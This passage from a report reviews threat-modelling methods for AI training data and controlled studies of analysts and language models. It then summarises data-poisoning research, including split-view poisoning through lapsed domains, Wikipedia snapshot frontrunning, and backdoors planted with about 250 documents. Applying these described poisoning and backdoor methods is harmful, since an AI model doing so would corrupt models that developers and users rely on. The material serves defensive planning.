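| Held-out test cases | Accuracy on them doesn't reflect what the organisation needs | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

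Requirements are a useful entry for planners because they exist before any of the other data. Mauri and Damiani know of no direct attack on requirements, but they cite legal liability that arose from defective ones, including in medical diagnosis.

The table's entry for raw data omits tampering, although one of the attacks described beside it involves secretly modifying raw data. Mauri and Damiani also assign tampering to raw data in their case study. An analyst who followed the table literally could miss an intruder who edits the pages in the health agency's page store.

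They also precisely define confidentiality for a training set. Let f be the training set, F the model trained on it, and F′ a second model trained on f − {e} + {r}, where a random entry r replaces one entry e. The training set is confidential if someone who observes F can learn no more about e than someone who observes F′. For the hospital, this means that someone who observes the agency's model can learn nothing about a patient that they couldn't have learned if the hospital had left out that patient's record. The definition gives planners a clear goal, but testing it directly for all 40,000 records would require training 40,000 more models.

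The case study concerns a large European renewable energy company that predicts equipment failures. Sensors send readings to a data logger, which signs them. The company's platform then adds labels and sends the training data to an outside platform, which trains the model. An attacker could inject false readings or change the labels on real ones. The logger's signatures prevent the first attack but not the second, because the company adds the labels after the logger has signed the readings. The health agency would have the same problem if its staff labelled a page as reliable after the scraper had hashed it and nobody hashed the label.

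Mauri and Damiani then score the threats with DREAD, Microsoft's old scoring scheme. Spoofing gets 4.0 out of 10 and tampering 4.4, so both are medium risks. Each figure is the average of five scores, so raising any one of the spoofing scores by two points would have produced a tie. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD can give inconsistent results, and use it only for a quick first assessment.

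### ThreatFinderAI: from a drawing to a list of threats

STRIDE-AI leaves all the looking up to the analyst. von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, present a program called ThreatFinderAI that does much of it automatically. It has seven steps:

1. The user names the most important asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
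2. The user draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets.
3. The program reads the assets from the drawing.
4. The program searches collections of AI threats from MITRE, OWASP and the EU's cybersecurity agency for threats to those assets.
5. The user decides which of the suggested threats are relevant.
6. The program suggests controls.
7. If the organisation wants a financial estimate, experts guess how often each failure might happen and what it would cost, and the program simulates the losses 100,000 times.

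Von der Assen and colleagues advise users to include the collection of training data in their diagram even when somebody else trained the model. The health agency's diagram traces its base model back only to the model-sharing site. If the team followed this advice, it would also include the developer's data collection, and would probably notice how little it knows about that step.

In the first test, four experts drew up a threat model for a platform that collects clinical data and trains models on it. They found 44 threats by hand. The program's collection contained 96 threats, including all 44. Seven people with no stated cybersecurity knowledge then used the program on the same platform, and the experts assessed their work.

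Four of the seven participants (two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist) found all the relevant threats. Von der Assen and colleagues conclude that participants "effectively identified all potential threats", which overstates the result because the other three missed some. Participants also chose from a list that included every relevant threat, so someone who selected all 96 threats would have found every one the experts listed, plus 52 they hadn't. The study doesn't report how many irrelevant threats each person kept, and it had no comparison group working without the program. Participants rated the program's usability at about 62 out of 100 on average, with scores from 45 to 85.

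The second test was at a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The program identified ten assets and suggested six threats to the confidentiality of customer information. The system's architect excluded threats from the development stage because the firm wasn't going to train a model on its customers' data. This left leaks through the prompt or the model's output, and theft from the existing customer database. Excluding development threats made sense for the law firm, but it would be dangerous at the health agency, where the hospital's records go into the training set.

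The financial estimates are harder to accept. The firm estimated that it might lose customers up to five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. The program's middle estimate of the total cost was 1.8 million francs. Multiplying the midpoints of the two ranges gives only 750,000 francs, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such estimates correct because there is so little data on AI risks.

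### Eight assets and nine things an attacker can do to them

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of the chip company Intel, sets out more precisely what an attacker can do to an asset. It lists eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, the results of that validation or monitoring, and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). It describes the dataset as the most critical.

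For each asset, the team chooses from nine capabilities that an attacker might have. Four concern reading: the attacker can read all of the asset, read part of it, infer something about it, or only observe when somebody uses it. Four concern writing: the attacker can change anything, make limited changes, influence the asset indirectly, or add new material without seeing the rest. The ninth is withholding the asset from the people who need it.

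"Contribute" is particularly useful for planning datasets. Suppose a dataset D combines D₁, from a source the attacker controls, with D₂, from a trusted source. The attacker can alter D₁ if the changes are subtle enough to get past the people labelling it, and can't see D₂. The attacker can therefore only contribute to D as a whole, but that may be enough to poison the model. Every web publisher on the health agency's list is in this position.

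The method has five steps, some of which can run in parallel:

1. For each stage of the project, the team records what an attacker could do to each asset by exploiting known weaknesses.
2. For anything that comes from outside, the team records what an attacker might already have done to it, with reasons.
3. Someone breaks each known attack down into the minimum capabilities it requires.
4. The team, or a program, compares the two lists to find the attacks that are possible.
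5. The team chooses responses.

The second step amounts to a trust model, and none of the other methods has a close equivalent. A team that downloads a dataset has to justify any limit it assumes on what an attacker could have done before the download. Acceptable reasons include provenance records, the producer's reputation, and wide use and study of the dataset. The last two are fairly weak, since a popular dataset is also an attractive target.

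Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use backdoors to illustrate the matching. In their example, the attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the model's inputs to include the trigger. At the health agency, publishers can contribute pages and anybody can type a question, so the attack is possible. But the second requirement is too strict. If the trigger were the brand name of a painkiller, patients would type it themselves, and the attacker would need access only to the training data. A program that required both capabilities could wrongly rule out a backdoor in a system that only trusted staff can use.

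The two trials cover an assistant that uses a company's documents to answer questions and an AI agent that writes Rust code. In the first, the analysis found that clever prompts might get past the filter around the language model. In the second, it showed how the agent could install a malicious software package with the same name as an internal one.

Both threats are plausible, but the trials barely use the method. The coding agent's assets include shell commands, file access and login credentials, which don't fit the eight types. Many of the capabilities are simply "read", "write" or "execute". The trials therefore provide little evidence that the more detailed categories helped anyone find a threat. A team would also have to write its own examples of validation criteria, because the published list repeats the examples for inputs, presumably by mistake.

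### ADMIn: starting from known attacks

*ADMIn*, a 2024 conference paper by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, reviews the research on attacks and sorts them into attacks on the dataset, the model and the input, which give the method its name. Attacks on the dataset are theft and poisoning. Theft includes copying the whole dataset, learning its general properties, and membership inference. Poisoning includes adding, changing and deleting data. Kumar et al. consider changing or deleting data harder than adding it, because the attacker has to know what data is there and get access to it.

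A team using ADMIn starts with a ready-made diagram of ten processes, from gathering requirements to monitoring the finished model. The team removes processes the project doesn't use and adds any that are missing. It then goes through the processes in order and notes which attacks could affect each one. If the team needs more detail, it can match the attacks to STRIDE categories.

Kumar and colleagues tried this with the developers of two systems. One is an app that identifies New Zealand plants and animals from photographs. It learns from iNaturalist, a public collection of wildlife observations, so there is no private dataset to steal. People generally trust the collection, but somebody could still break into it and poison the data.

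The other system finds potholes and similar road defects. Its training data is private, comes from customers and is stored in the cloud. The developers concluded that somebody could steal the data, and that poisoning was also a threat because they couldn't be sure the customers' data was trustworthy. But they dismissed interception because they trusted their cloud provider's security. They may have been right, but ADMIn doesn't require evidence for a decision like this. In the finished threat model, an attack that the team ruled out on trust can look the same as one that is technically impossible.

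### The Berryville Institute's list of 78 risks

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, provides part of the analysis in advance. It divides a generic system into nine components, starting with raw data, dataset assembly and the datasets themselves, and lists 78 risks. A team matches its own system to the nine components and considers the risks for each one.

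"An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems" ranks data poisoning second among its ten most important risks, data confidentiality fifth and data trustworthiness sixth. It advises engineers to work out how much of the training data an attacker could alter, and how freely. It also covers what happens if the law requires a team to delete data that a model has already learned from.

Unlike ADMIn's catalogue of attacks, the list includes honest mistakes. One example is giving an image classifier information about the camera as well as the image. If the dog pictures are high-resolution stock photos and the cat pictures are mostly memes, the model may learn to classify them by properties of the file rather than by the animal shown. Another risk is a feedback loop, in which a model's output becomes part of its own training data. The health agency should consider this risk because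 chatbots may have written some of the web pages it scrapes.

McGraw and colleagues show how Google's translation system fits the nine components, and note that Google hasn't made all the sources of its training data clear. They don't analyse that system's risks, so the example illustrates their method without testing it.

In *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack welcomed the work but found the list hard to use. Some entries describe what an attacker does, others failures, and others consequences. He couldn't tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage". He called the document "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", but added that researchers could test how well its intended readers can use it.

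In January 2024, BIML published a version covering 81 risks of large language models. McGraw attributes 23 of them to foundation models whose workings are hidden from their users. Dark Reading (2024) reported that users typically know little about how developers collected and cleaned the training data. The health agency can put such risks in its register, but it can't investigate them without the developer's help.

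### Three methods on one email system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues applied three methods to the same system in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (July 2026). They had not devised any of the methods, which makes their study more independent than the others.

In June 2025, researchers searched a database of research literature and found 337 papers. They narrowed these to 137 by reading titles and abstracts, then to eight by reading the full texts. The eight papers cover six methods, because two are about STRIDE-AI and two are about ThreatFinderAI. The researchers wanted methods that suited generative AI and had been applied in a case study, but they relaxed the second condition to include a third method. They excluded STRIDE-AI because they classed it as a method for traditional machine learning.

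The researchers chose ThreatFinderAI, ADMIn and the AI-as-a-Service framework, which Gülen and colleagues published in 2024. That framework groups assets under data, model, environment and process, and gives STRIDE threats and possible responses for each group. The researchers write that ADMIn was the exception to their case-study rule, but their table lists a case study for ADMIn and only a proof of concept for the AI-as-a-Service framework.

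The system belongs to a small or medium-sized firm. It reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports. It has ten processes, three of which use language models, along with seven data stores, 27 data flows and two outside parties. The researchers examined only the four processes and 11 data flows they considered closest to the language models, although their description of the system lists three such processes. They did not analyse the data stores.

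They compared the results with OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language model applications. One of the ten, weaknesses in vector databases, didn't apply. All three methods found data and model poisoning, disclosure of sensitive information, and attacks that use up computing resources. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI also found prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the model's input, at all four processes, but the AI-as-a-Service framework missed it.

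None of the methods found supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive powers for the model, leaks of its hidden instructions, or misinformation. The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine relevant categories, and the other two methods covered four each.

The supply-chain result is the most worrying for anyone planning a dataset, since the NSA guidance lists the data supply chain as the only data risk at the planning stage. Part of the gap may come from how threats were labelled. The developers of the New Zealand app used ADMIn to identify a break-in at their data supplier, but recorded it as poisoning. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues assigned a threat to an OWASP category only when the match was clear, so they may have undercounted. But they also found that none of the methods has symbols or catalogue entries for things like third-party machine learning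 libraries, so a team would have to remember to add those itself.

The success with poisoning is less impressive than it looks because the firm doesn't train its own models, so "poisoning" here mostly means malicious material in the emails and records that the system processes. The AI-as-a-Service framework doesn't list data poisoning explicitly, and the researchers counted it under tampering. The study can't show whether any of the three methods would have helped a team identify a poisoned training set.

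Seven members of the firm's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven questions, including how well it identified threats specific to generative AI and how much effort it would take to use regularly. The AI-as-a-Service framework scored higher than ADMIn on finding important threats, finding threats the team would have missed, suggesting clear responses, and fitting into existing work. One likely reason is that much of ADMIn deals with attacks on models, which mattered less to a firm that rents its models. All three methods got their lowest scores for threats involving people's behaviour.

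The staff had read a report that described each method, its results and its coverage of the OWASP list, but they hadn't used any of the methods, so their ratings for effort are guesses. They also knew which method had the best coverage before they rated it. Their comments are more useful than their ratings. They valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoning and data leaks, and one person doubted that the team would have noticed leaks through cloud services on its own. To adopt a method, they wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to the system where they already track their work.

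### What a case study can establish

The case studies show that people can use these methods on real systems and get specific, useful findings, such as the unsigned labels at the energy company. They can't show that a method finds most of the threats, because nobody has a complete list to compare the findings with.

In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi applied ordinary STRIDE to a healthcare system that monitors patients at home. They found 18 threats to its machine learning parts, eight specific to machine learning and ten conventional. Because they had no list of correct answers, they asked four experts from their own professional networks to review the results. All four agreed that the threats were relevant, but the experts also named threats that the analysis had missed or underplayed, including insiders, human error and backdoors. Expert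 agreement that the listed threats are relevant is therefore poor evidence that the list is complete.

Tests by a method's own authors have another weakness. The authors know how they meant the method to work, and their expertise may help them find threats that another team would miss. Kumar and colleagues, for example, took the developers through ADMIn themselves. Authors also choose which system to test, and the energy company in the STRIDE-AI study was a partner in the EU project that helped to fund the research. The findings may still be correct, but a team using only the published instructions might do worse. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues avoided this conflict of interest, but they studied only one system, and they both applied the methods and scored the results.

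### Assets first or attacks first?

Kumar and colleagues argue for starting with attacks because researchers have already published many. A team can apply a catalogue of attacks from the literature directly to its software. They also argue that asset-centred methods may suit developers and vendors, but not organisations that use somebody else's AI software.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about those organisations. Tracing an attack step by step requires a team to understand every part of the system that the attack passes through, and a customer often can't see how a supplier built a dataset or model. A team that starts with assets can record an assumption about the supplied dataset and continue. It can also reuse its analysis when someone publishes a new attack, instead of examining the whole product again. Security staff who know little about AI can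 still work out that a certain weakness would let somebody alter the training data.

Whether to start with attacks or assets probably depends on what the organisation knows. A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic program may not know which datasets went into it, but it can use a list of attacks to question the vendor. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this, since they worked with developers in both of their case studies. The health agency is choosing its own data and knows its planned sources before it knows much else, so it has good reason to start with assets.

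The promised savings from reuse also depend on somebody keeping an up-to-date catalogue of attacks, broken down into the capabilities they require. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues were still developing theirs. Their method needs knowledge of attacks, and so does ThreatFinderAI, which starts from a drawing of assets but takes its threats from published collections. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept that the two approaches are complementary and that teams will benefit most from using both.

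Jaal and Bahsi think the choice of method matters less than whether a group of people with different backgrounds can use it. They criticise STRIDE-AI as complex for security staff who don't know safety engineering, and find it unclear how its threats relate to its diagram. They prefer ordinary STRIDE because threat modelling is a discussion among such people, and STRIDE is widely known and easy to understand.

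The health agency could follow this advice and still borrow from the other methods. It could keep its STRIDE diagram, record whether each outsider can read, change or only contribute to each dataset, and then check the data risks on the Berryville list for anything it has missed. Nobody tested this combination in these case studies, but each addition addresses a specific weakness in the agency's current approach, and neither requires the pharmacist to learn a new kind of diagram.

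## Controlled studies of how well people and language models find threats

Unlike case studies, controlled studies can estimate how many threats people miss. Experimenters choose a fairly small system, write their own list of its threats, and score other people's work against that list.

They use two main scores. Precision is the share of the reported threats that are real, and recall is the share of the real threats that somebody reported. Suppose that the health agency's record store faces 20 real threats. An analyst lists ten threats, and eight of them are real:

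precision = 8 / 10 = 80%

recall = 8 / 20 = 40%

Low precision wastes time, because somebody has to look into each false threat. Low recall is more dangerous, because nobody plans a response to a threat that isn't in the register. It is also harder to notice, since reviewing the register can reveal false entries but not missing ones.

### How many threats students found with STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 students in the last year of a computer science master's degree apply STRIDE to a system for publishing newspapers online. In the first two years of the study, ten teams of three to five students worked from about 50 pages of documentation. The system was at an early design stage and had no logins, activity logs or encryption. After three lectures and a four-hour lab session, the teams had about ten days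 to finish.

Average precision was 81% and average recall was 36%, but the teams varied a lot. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts for three teams.

| Team | Real threats found | Real threats missed | False threats reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 44 | 1 | 94% | 27% |
| 9 | 53 | 2 | 15 | 78% | 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 52 | 7 | 53% | 13% |

Team 9's list was far more useful than team 8's, even though it had 15 mistakes and team 8's had only one in 17 entries. A manager who reviewed team 8's list would probably have been satisfied with it. If team 9 is excluded, average recall falls to 29%.

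The teams found 1.8 real threats per hour of work, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. If each of the 97 boxes in the health agency's STRIDE analysis held one real threat, finding and documenting them all at the slower rate would take about 108 hours. The number of real threats a team found had no clear relation to the time it spent.

The teams missed more denial of service threats than threats of any other category, almost three times as many as they found. They reported about as many false repudiation threats as real ones, often because the students described them too vaguely. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that the teams kept forgetting, but didn't find any. The length of the checklists seemed to overwhelm the students.

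This suggests that different teams miss different threats, which strengthens the case for a second, separate list. If two groups each found 36% of the threats and their findings were independent, together they would find about 59% (1 − 0.64²). Groups with the same training will find more of the same threats, so the real gain would be smaller.

The students didn't realise how much they had missed. They rated the difficulty of finding threats as normal, and their final exams confirmed the impression that they were overconfident. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more threats.

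In the third year, four new teams analysed a version of the system with logins and access controls. Precision was 76% and recall 31%. These teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, they all assumed that users would somehow prove who they were, although the task asked them to deal with this. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions, and monitoring of login attempts. This is some evidence that threat modelling changes what people plan to build. But no comparison group spent the same time reconsidering its requirements without STRIDE, so part of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

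The recall figures also depend on the reference list. Two of the researchers made it by deciding which entries in Microsoft's published catalogue of threats applied to the system, and a reported threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry. A threat outside the catalogue couldn't count as missed, and reporting one would have lowered a team's precision. For example, the health agency's threat from a supplement seller might well have counted as a mistake.

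The choice of STRIDE variant doesn't seem to make much difference. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared going through a diagram element by element with going interaction by interaction. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, report that teams did somewhat better when they worked by interaction, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

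### Diagrams and written descriptions

Nearly all of these methods start with a data flow diagram, so it matters whether the diagram helps. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 master's students the source code and a short description of an application and asked them six questions about it. Each student did this in two sessions, with a similar application in each, and had a data flow diagram with links to the relevant code in only one of them.

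Students scored 6.75 out of 9 on average with the diagrams and 4.79 without them, an improvement of 41%. The biggest gain was on a question about which other services a particular service connects to, where the average score doubled. The diagrams also seemed to help students notice that encryption was missing, which is hard to see in code because there is nothing to find. Students took about 35 minutes with or without the diagrams.

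The result is encouraging, but it doesn't transfer easily to planning. A program had drawn the diagrams from finished code and labelled them with security features, so they contained many of the answers. A planning team has no code and has to draw what it intends to build. If the health agency's diagram wrongly shows an encrypted connection to the hospital, people who rely on it will make the same mistake. The students also only had to find facts about a system. Knowing that a connection is unencrypted can help someone find a threat, but the experiment didn't test whether the students would go on to find one.

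Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, tested a later step, when a team decides which of the threats already listed are real. They gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and invented threats. Some students had a data flow diagram as well as a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. Students with sequence diagrams thought the data flow diagrams were more useful, but having both made no significant difference to how well they told real threats from invented ones.

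Written material may help more at this step. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarise the experiment in their comparison of three methods, and report that descriptions of the case and the threats were sometimes more useful than the diagrams. The health agency should therefore write a full sentence for each threat in its register. A reviewer can judge little from "Tampering, page store", but can check "somebody buys a publisher's lapsed address and posts false doses there before the scraper's next visit" against the plan.

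### Assumptions that remove threats from the list

Analysts also miss threats by deliberately ruling them out. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, collected 640 written assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system, which delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. The analysts were 91 master's students and five experts. The students worked on paper for two and a half hours.

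About 59% of the assumptions excluded threats. For example, assuming that "encryption keys are stored safely" rules out every attack that begins with a stolen key. The analysts stated the effect on the threat model for only about 30% of the assumptions, so Van Landuyt and Joosen had to infer the rest from the surrounding documents. They couldn't tell why the analysts had made 14 of the assumptions.

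Most of the assumptions were at least plausible, but a quarter of the students and one of the five experts made at least one that was implausible. One analyst assumed that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports show who has received and read each document. Most students (85%) said that assumptions were difficult to specify.

The study covers only assumptions that people wrote down, so it can't show how many they left out. People usually didn't record which threats an assumption ruled out, so if the assumption later turns out to be false, the team won't know which threats to reconsider.

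About 12% of the assumptions relied on trust in an outside party, and more than half of those did so only implicitly. One participant noted that the outside providers had all signed service agreements and "will behave accordingly", which is a trust model with a contract as its only evidence. Van Landuyt and Joosen argue that teams should make trust models explicit and update them as the system changes, so that they can see which threats return when a trusted party misbehaves.

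The health agency's trust model already records what would end its trust in each source. It needs another column for the threats that the team dismissed because of that trust. Suppose the team left false diagnoses out of its threat register because the hospital's doctors had no reason to invent them. Two years later, the hospital admits that staff exaggerated some diagnoses to increase its payments. With the extra column, the data lead can see that false diagnoses are now a threat and find out which records are affected.

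Van Landuyt and Joosen also describe a form that Adam Shostack suggests for recording assumptions. It has spaces for the consequences if an assumption is wrong, the person to ask and the person following up. The agency could add these to its register, and the team could use the listed consequences to decide which assumptions to check before collecting data.

### Language models as advisers

A language model could help with low recall because it doesn't tire partway through a checklist. Mbaka and Tuma ran a pilot study with 41 master's students and ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo. Each student judged ten real threats and ten invented ones across two software scenarios. Some students got a data flow diagram, some had to ask ChatGPT about the threats, some got the diagram and had to ask ChatGPT, and the rest had neither. The last column below combines the published averages for each group.

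| What the students had | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Invented threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct judgements, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Scenario and diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Scenario and ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| All three | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students who used ChatGPT accepted more real threats, but also more invented ones. For students who had only ChatGPT, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Students who had all the aids did barely better than flipping a coin, which would get ten right on average. Each group had only about ten students, so the differences could be partly due to chance. The study was meant to prepare for a larger one with practitioners.

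The model is now several generations old, and a current one would almost certainly give better advice, but the students' behaviour may be slower to change. Everyone with access to ChatGPT took the first advice it gave, and most of them were new to security. A better model makes this habit less harmful on average, but people who have stopped checking the advice will still accept its remaining mistakes.

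### Language models as authors of threat models

Newer tools have the model write the threats itself. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a system that would draft threat models for applications containing a language model, working from design documents and earlier threat models. It would also update the draft when the design changes and give each draft a "health score". The proposal has had one early trial, again with ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo. Given a description of a simple application and a vague request, ChatGPT responded with questions about whether to cover the whole system or one component, and which list of threats to follow. The trial had no reference answer and produced no score. Jedrzejewski and colleagues say there is no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model, and they plan to make one.

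*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool closest to the health agency's needs. It looks for privacy threats throughout the life of an AI system, including data collection. The user describes each data flow by its source, destination, type of data, sensitivity and stage in the life cycle. A search program then picks the seven most relevant passages from two collections, one on conventional privacy threats and the other on attacks on models, such as membership inference. The language model uses these passages to list threats, with a reason and a source for each. The tool needs only a planned data flow, so a team could use it before collecting any data.

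Savaliya and colleagues used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.1 405B, to try it on two AI systems. Newer models have since surpassed both. They report broad coverage of the privacy categories and consistent results between the two models. Neither finding shows that the threats were real, because a list can include every category and still contain mistakes, and two models given the same seven passages may well make the same mistakes.

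*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) reports a more systematic test of a narrower task, assigning threats to 5G mobile networks to the STRIDE categories. The test covered eight models in 52 configurations, including some models adapted for telecommunications or security. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Stronger models have come out since the test in May 2026, so it is poor evidence of what the best models can do now. Classifying threats is also a different skill from finding them. The health agency's main difficulty was noticing the supplement seller, so it would gain little from a model that could only classify threats.

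*ThreatForest* (2026) uses several AI agents to write attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller steps, and to match those steps to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. This work previously needed a specialist, so the tool would appeal to teams without one, but those teams would also struggle to spot its errors.

For now, a sensible approach is for the health agency's team to write its own list of threats before asking a strong current model what is missing, so that the model doesn't influence the first list. Someone should then check each of the model's suggestions against the plan and write down why it is real, because the students in the pilot were too ready to agree.

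### Students, conventional software and answer keys

None of these experiments tested how well people find threats to a training dataset that a team is still planning. The study by Scandariato and colleagues came closest in timing, because its first ten teams analysed an early design. But the system was conventional software, without labels that an attacker could flip or scraped pages that an attacker could poison. PriMod4AI covers AI systems, but its published findings concern coverage and consistency and don't compare teams that used it with teams that didn't.

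Most of the participants were students, so the recall figures are hard to apply to professionals. Experienced analysts might find more threats, although the students had 7.5 hours of lectures, while Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training in threat modelling. Van Landuyt and Joosen's five experts used 74% of their assumptions to exclude threats, compared with 58% for the students. Five people are too few to show whether experts in general do this more, or whether they are better at choosing what to exclude.

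The reference answers are a more basic problem, because the experimenters wrote them. In one of Mbaka and Tuma's invented threats, an outsider without an account adds code to a project on GitHub. They explain that the threat isn't real because project owners can turn on rules that protect the code. But they didn't specify, in the assumption printed with the threat, whether the owner had done so. A student who marked the threat as real might have assumed that the owner hadn't, and would have lost a point.

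*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes checking analysts' results against software with deliberate security flaws instead of an expert's list. These flaws can be shown to work, so an analyst who misses one has missed a real threat. This method suits finished software, but it can't be used on a dataset that is still being planned because there is nothing to attack yet.

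Researchers could adapt the idea by working backwards from real incidents. They would take a project whose training data somebody poisoned, reconstruct the plan as it stood before data collection began, and give it to analysts who didn't know about the attack. They could then count how many analysts listed that attack, and compare different methods, people and language models. At least one threat on the answer key would then come from a real attacker instead of the experimenters. An expert would still need to judge the analysts' other suggestions, and a language model might already have read about the incident.

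## Poisoning experiments and what they imply about likely adversaries

The health agency guessed a likelihood of 3 for false advice on a scraped site (row M1) and 1 for a backdoor in the base model (row M3). Poisoning experiments give a rough idea of how many pages, how much money and whose access an attacker would need, but they can't settle either score.

Most early researchers assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the resulting damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could get bad data into a large dataset, and identifies two ways to do it.

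### Lapsed web addresses and scheduled snapshots

Many publishers of image datasets release only a list of web addresses with captions, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Users must download the images from those addresses, perhaps years later. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at an address after the publisher has compiled the list, so users download something the publisher never saw. Website owners often let their domain names expire, and anyone can then buy them.

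Carlini and colleagues calculated the cost of buying lapsed addresses in ten datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. For $1,000 the share was larger, although their text gives a range across datasets of 0.02% to 0.79% and their table gives 0.01% to 0.61%. Older lists were generally easier targets, but one list was already vulnerable on the day its publisher released it, because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some addresses had lapsed in the meantime.

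Changing a very small share of a dataset can be enough to poison a model. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. The model then mislabelled a picture of their choice 60% of the time. In another version of the test, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

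Frontrunning poisoning works on data copied on a schedule. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but many developers train on the snapshots of all its articles that Wikipedia regularly publishes. If an attacker alters an article just before a snapshot, the bad text stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer corrects the article minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, and from 0.95% to 25.3% of Wikipedia in other languages. They based these estimates on past edits and made none of their own. They expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

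As a defence, six of the datasets now come with a hash of each image, and the most popular downloading program has an option to check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no hashes. The researchers also told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back long enough to include later corrections. They don't report that Wikipedia did either.

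Hash checks also discard harmless pictures, which may tempt teams to switch them off. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Many websites resize or recompress their pictures, so a strict check would discard 1.8 million pictures to guard against an attack that may never happen. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used split-view poisoning and found none. The one suspicious address belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

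The health agency would have a split view of its own if a supplement seller bought an approved site's lapsed address before the scraper visited. The scraper would then copy pages that the pharmacist never saw. An average site supplies 5,000 pages, or 0.25% of the collection. The agency can make this much harder by scraping soon after approval and checking who owns each address on the day it scrapes.

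### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier experiments with language models often assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on much of the web, that would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

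Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

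The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The difference between a fixed number and a fixed share grows with the size of the collection:

| Documents in the collection | 250 documents as a share | Documents an attacker would need to supply 0.1% |
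|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.42% | 60 |
| 2 million | 0.0125% | 2,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | 1 million |

Collecting more clean pages would protect the agency if attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the data. If they need a fixed number of poisoned pages, another million clean pages won't weaken the attack and will make the poison harder for a pharmacist to find by sampling. The buyer of a lapsed address would control 5,000 pages, which is more than either 250 or 2,000, so the agency would have little protection from that buyer in either case.

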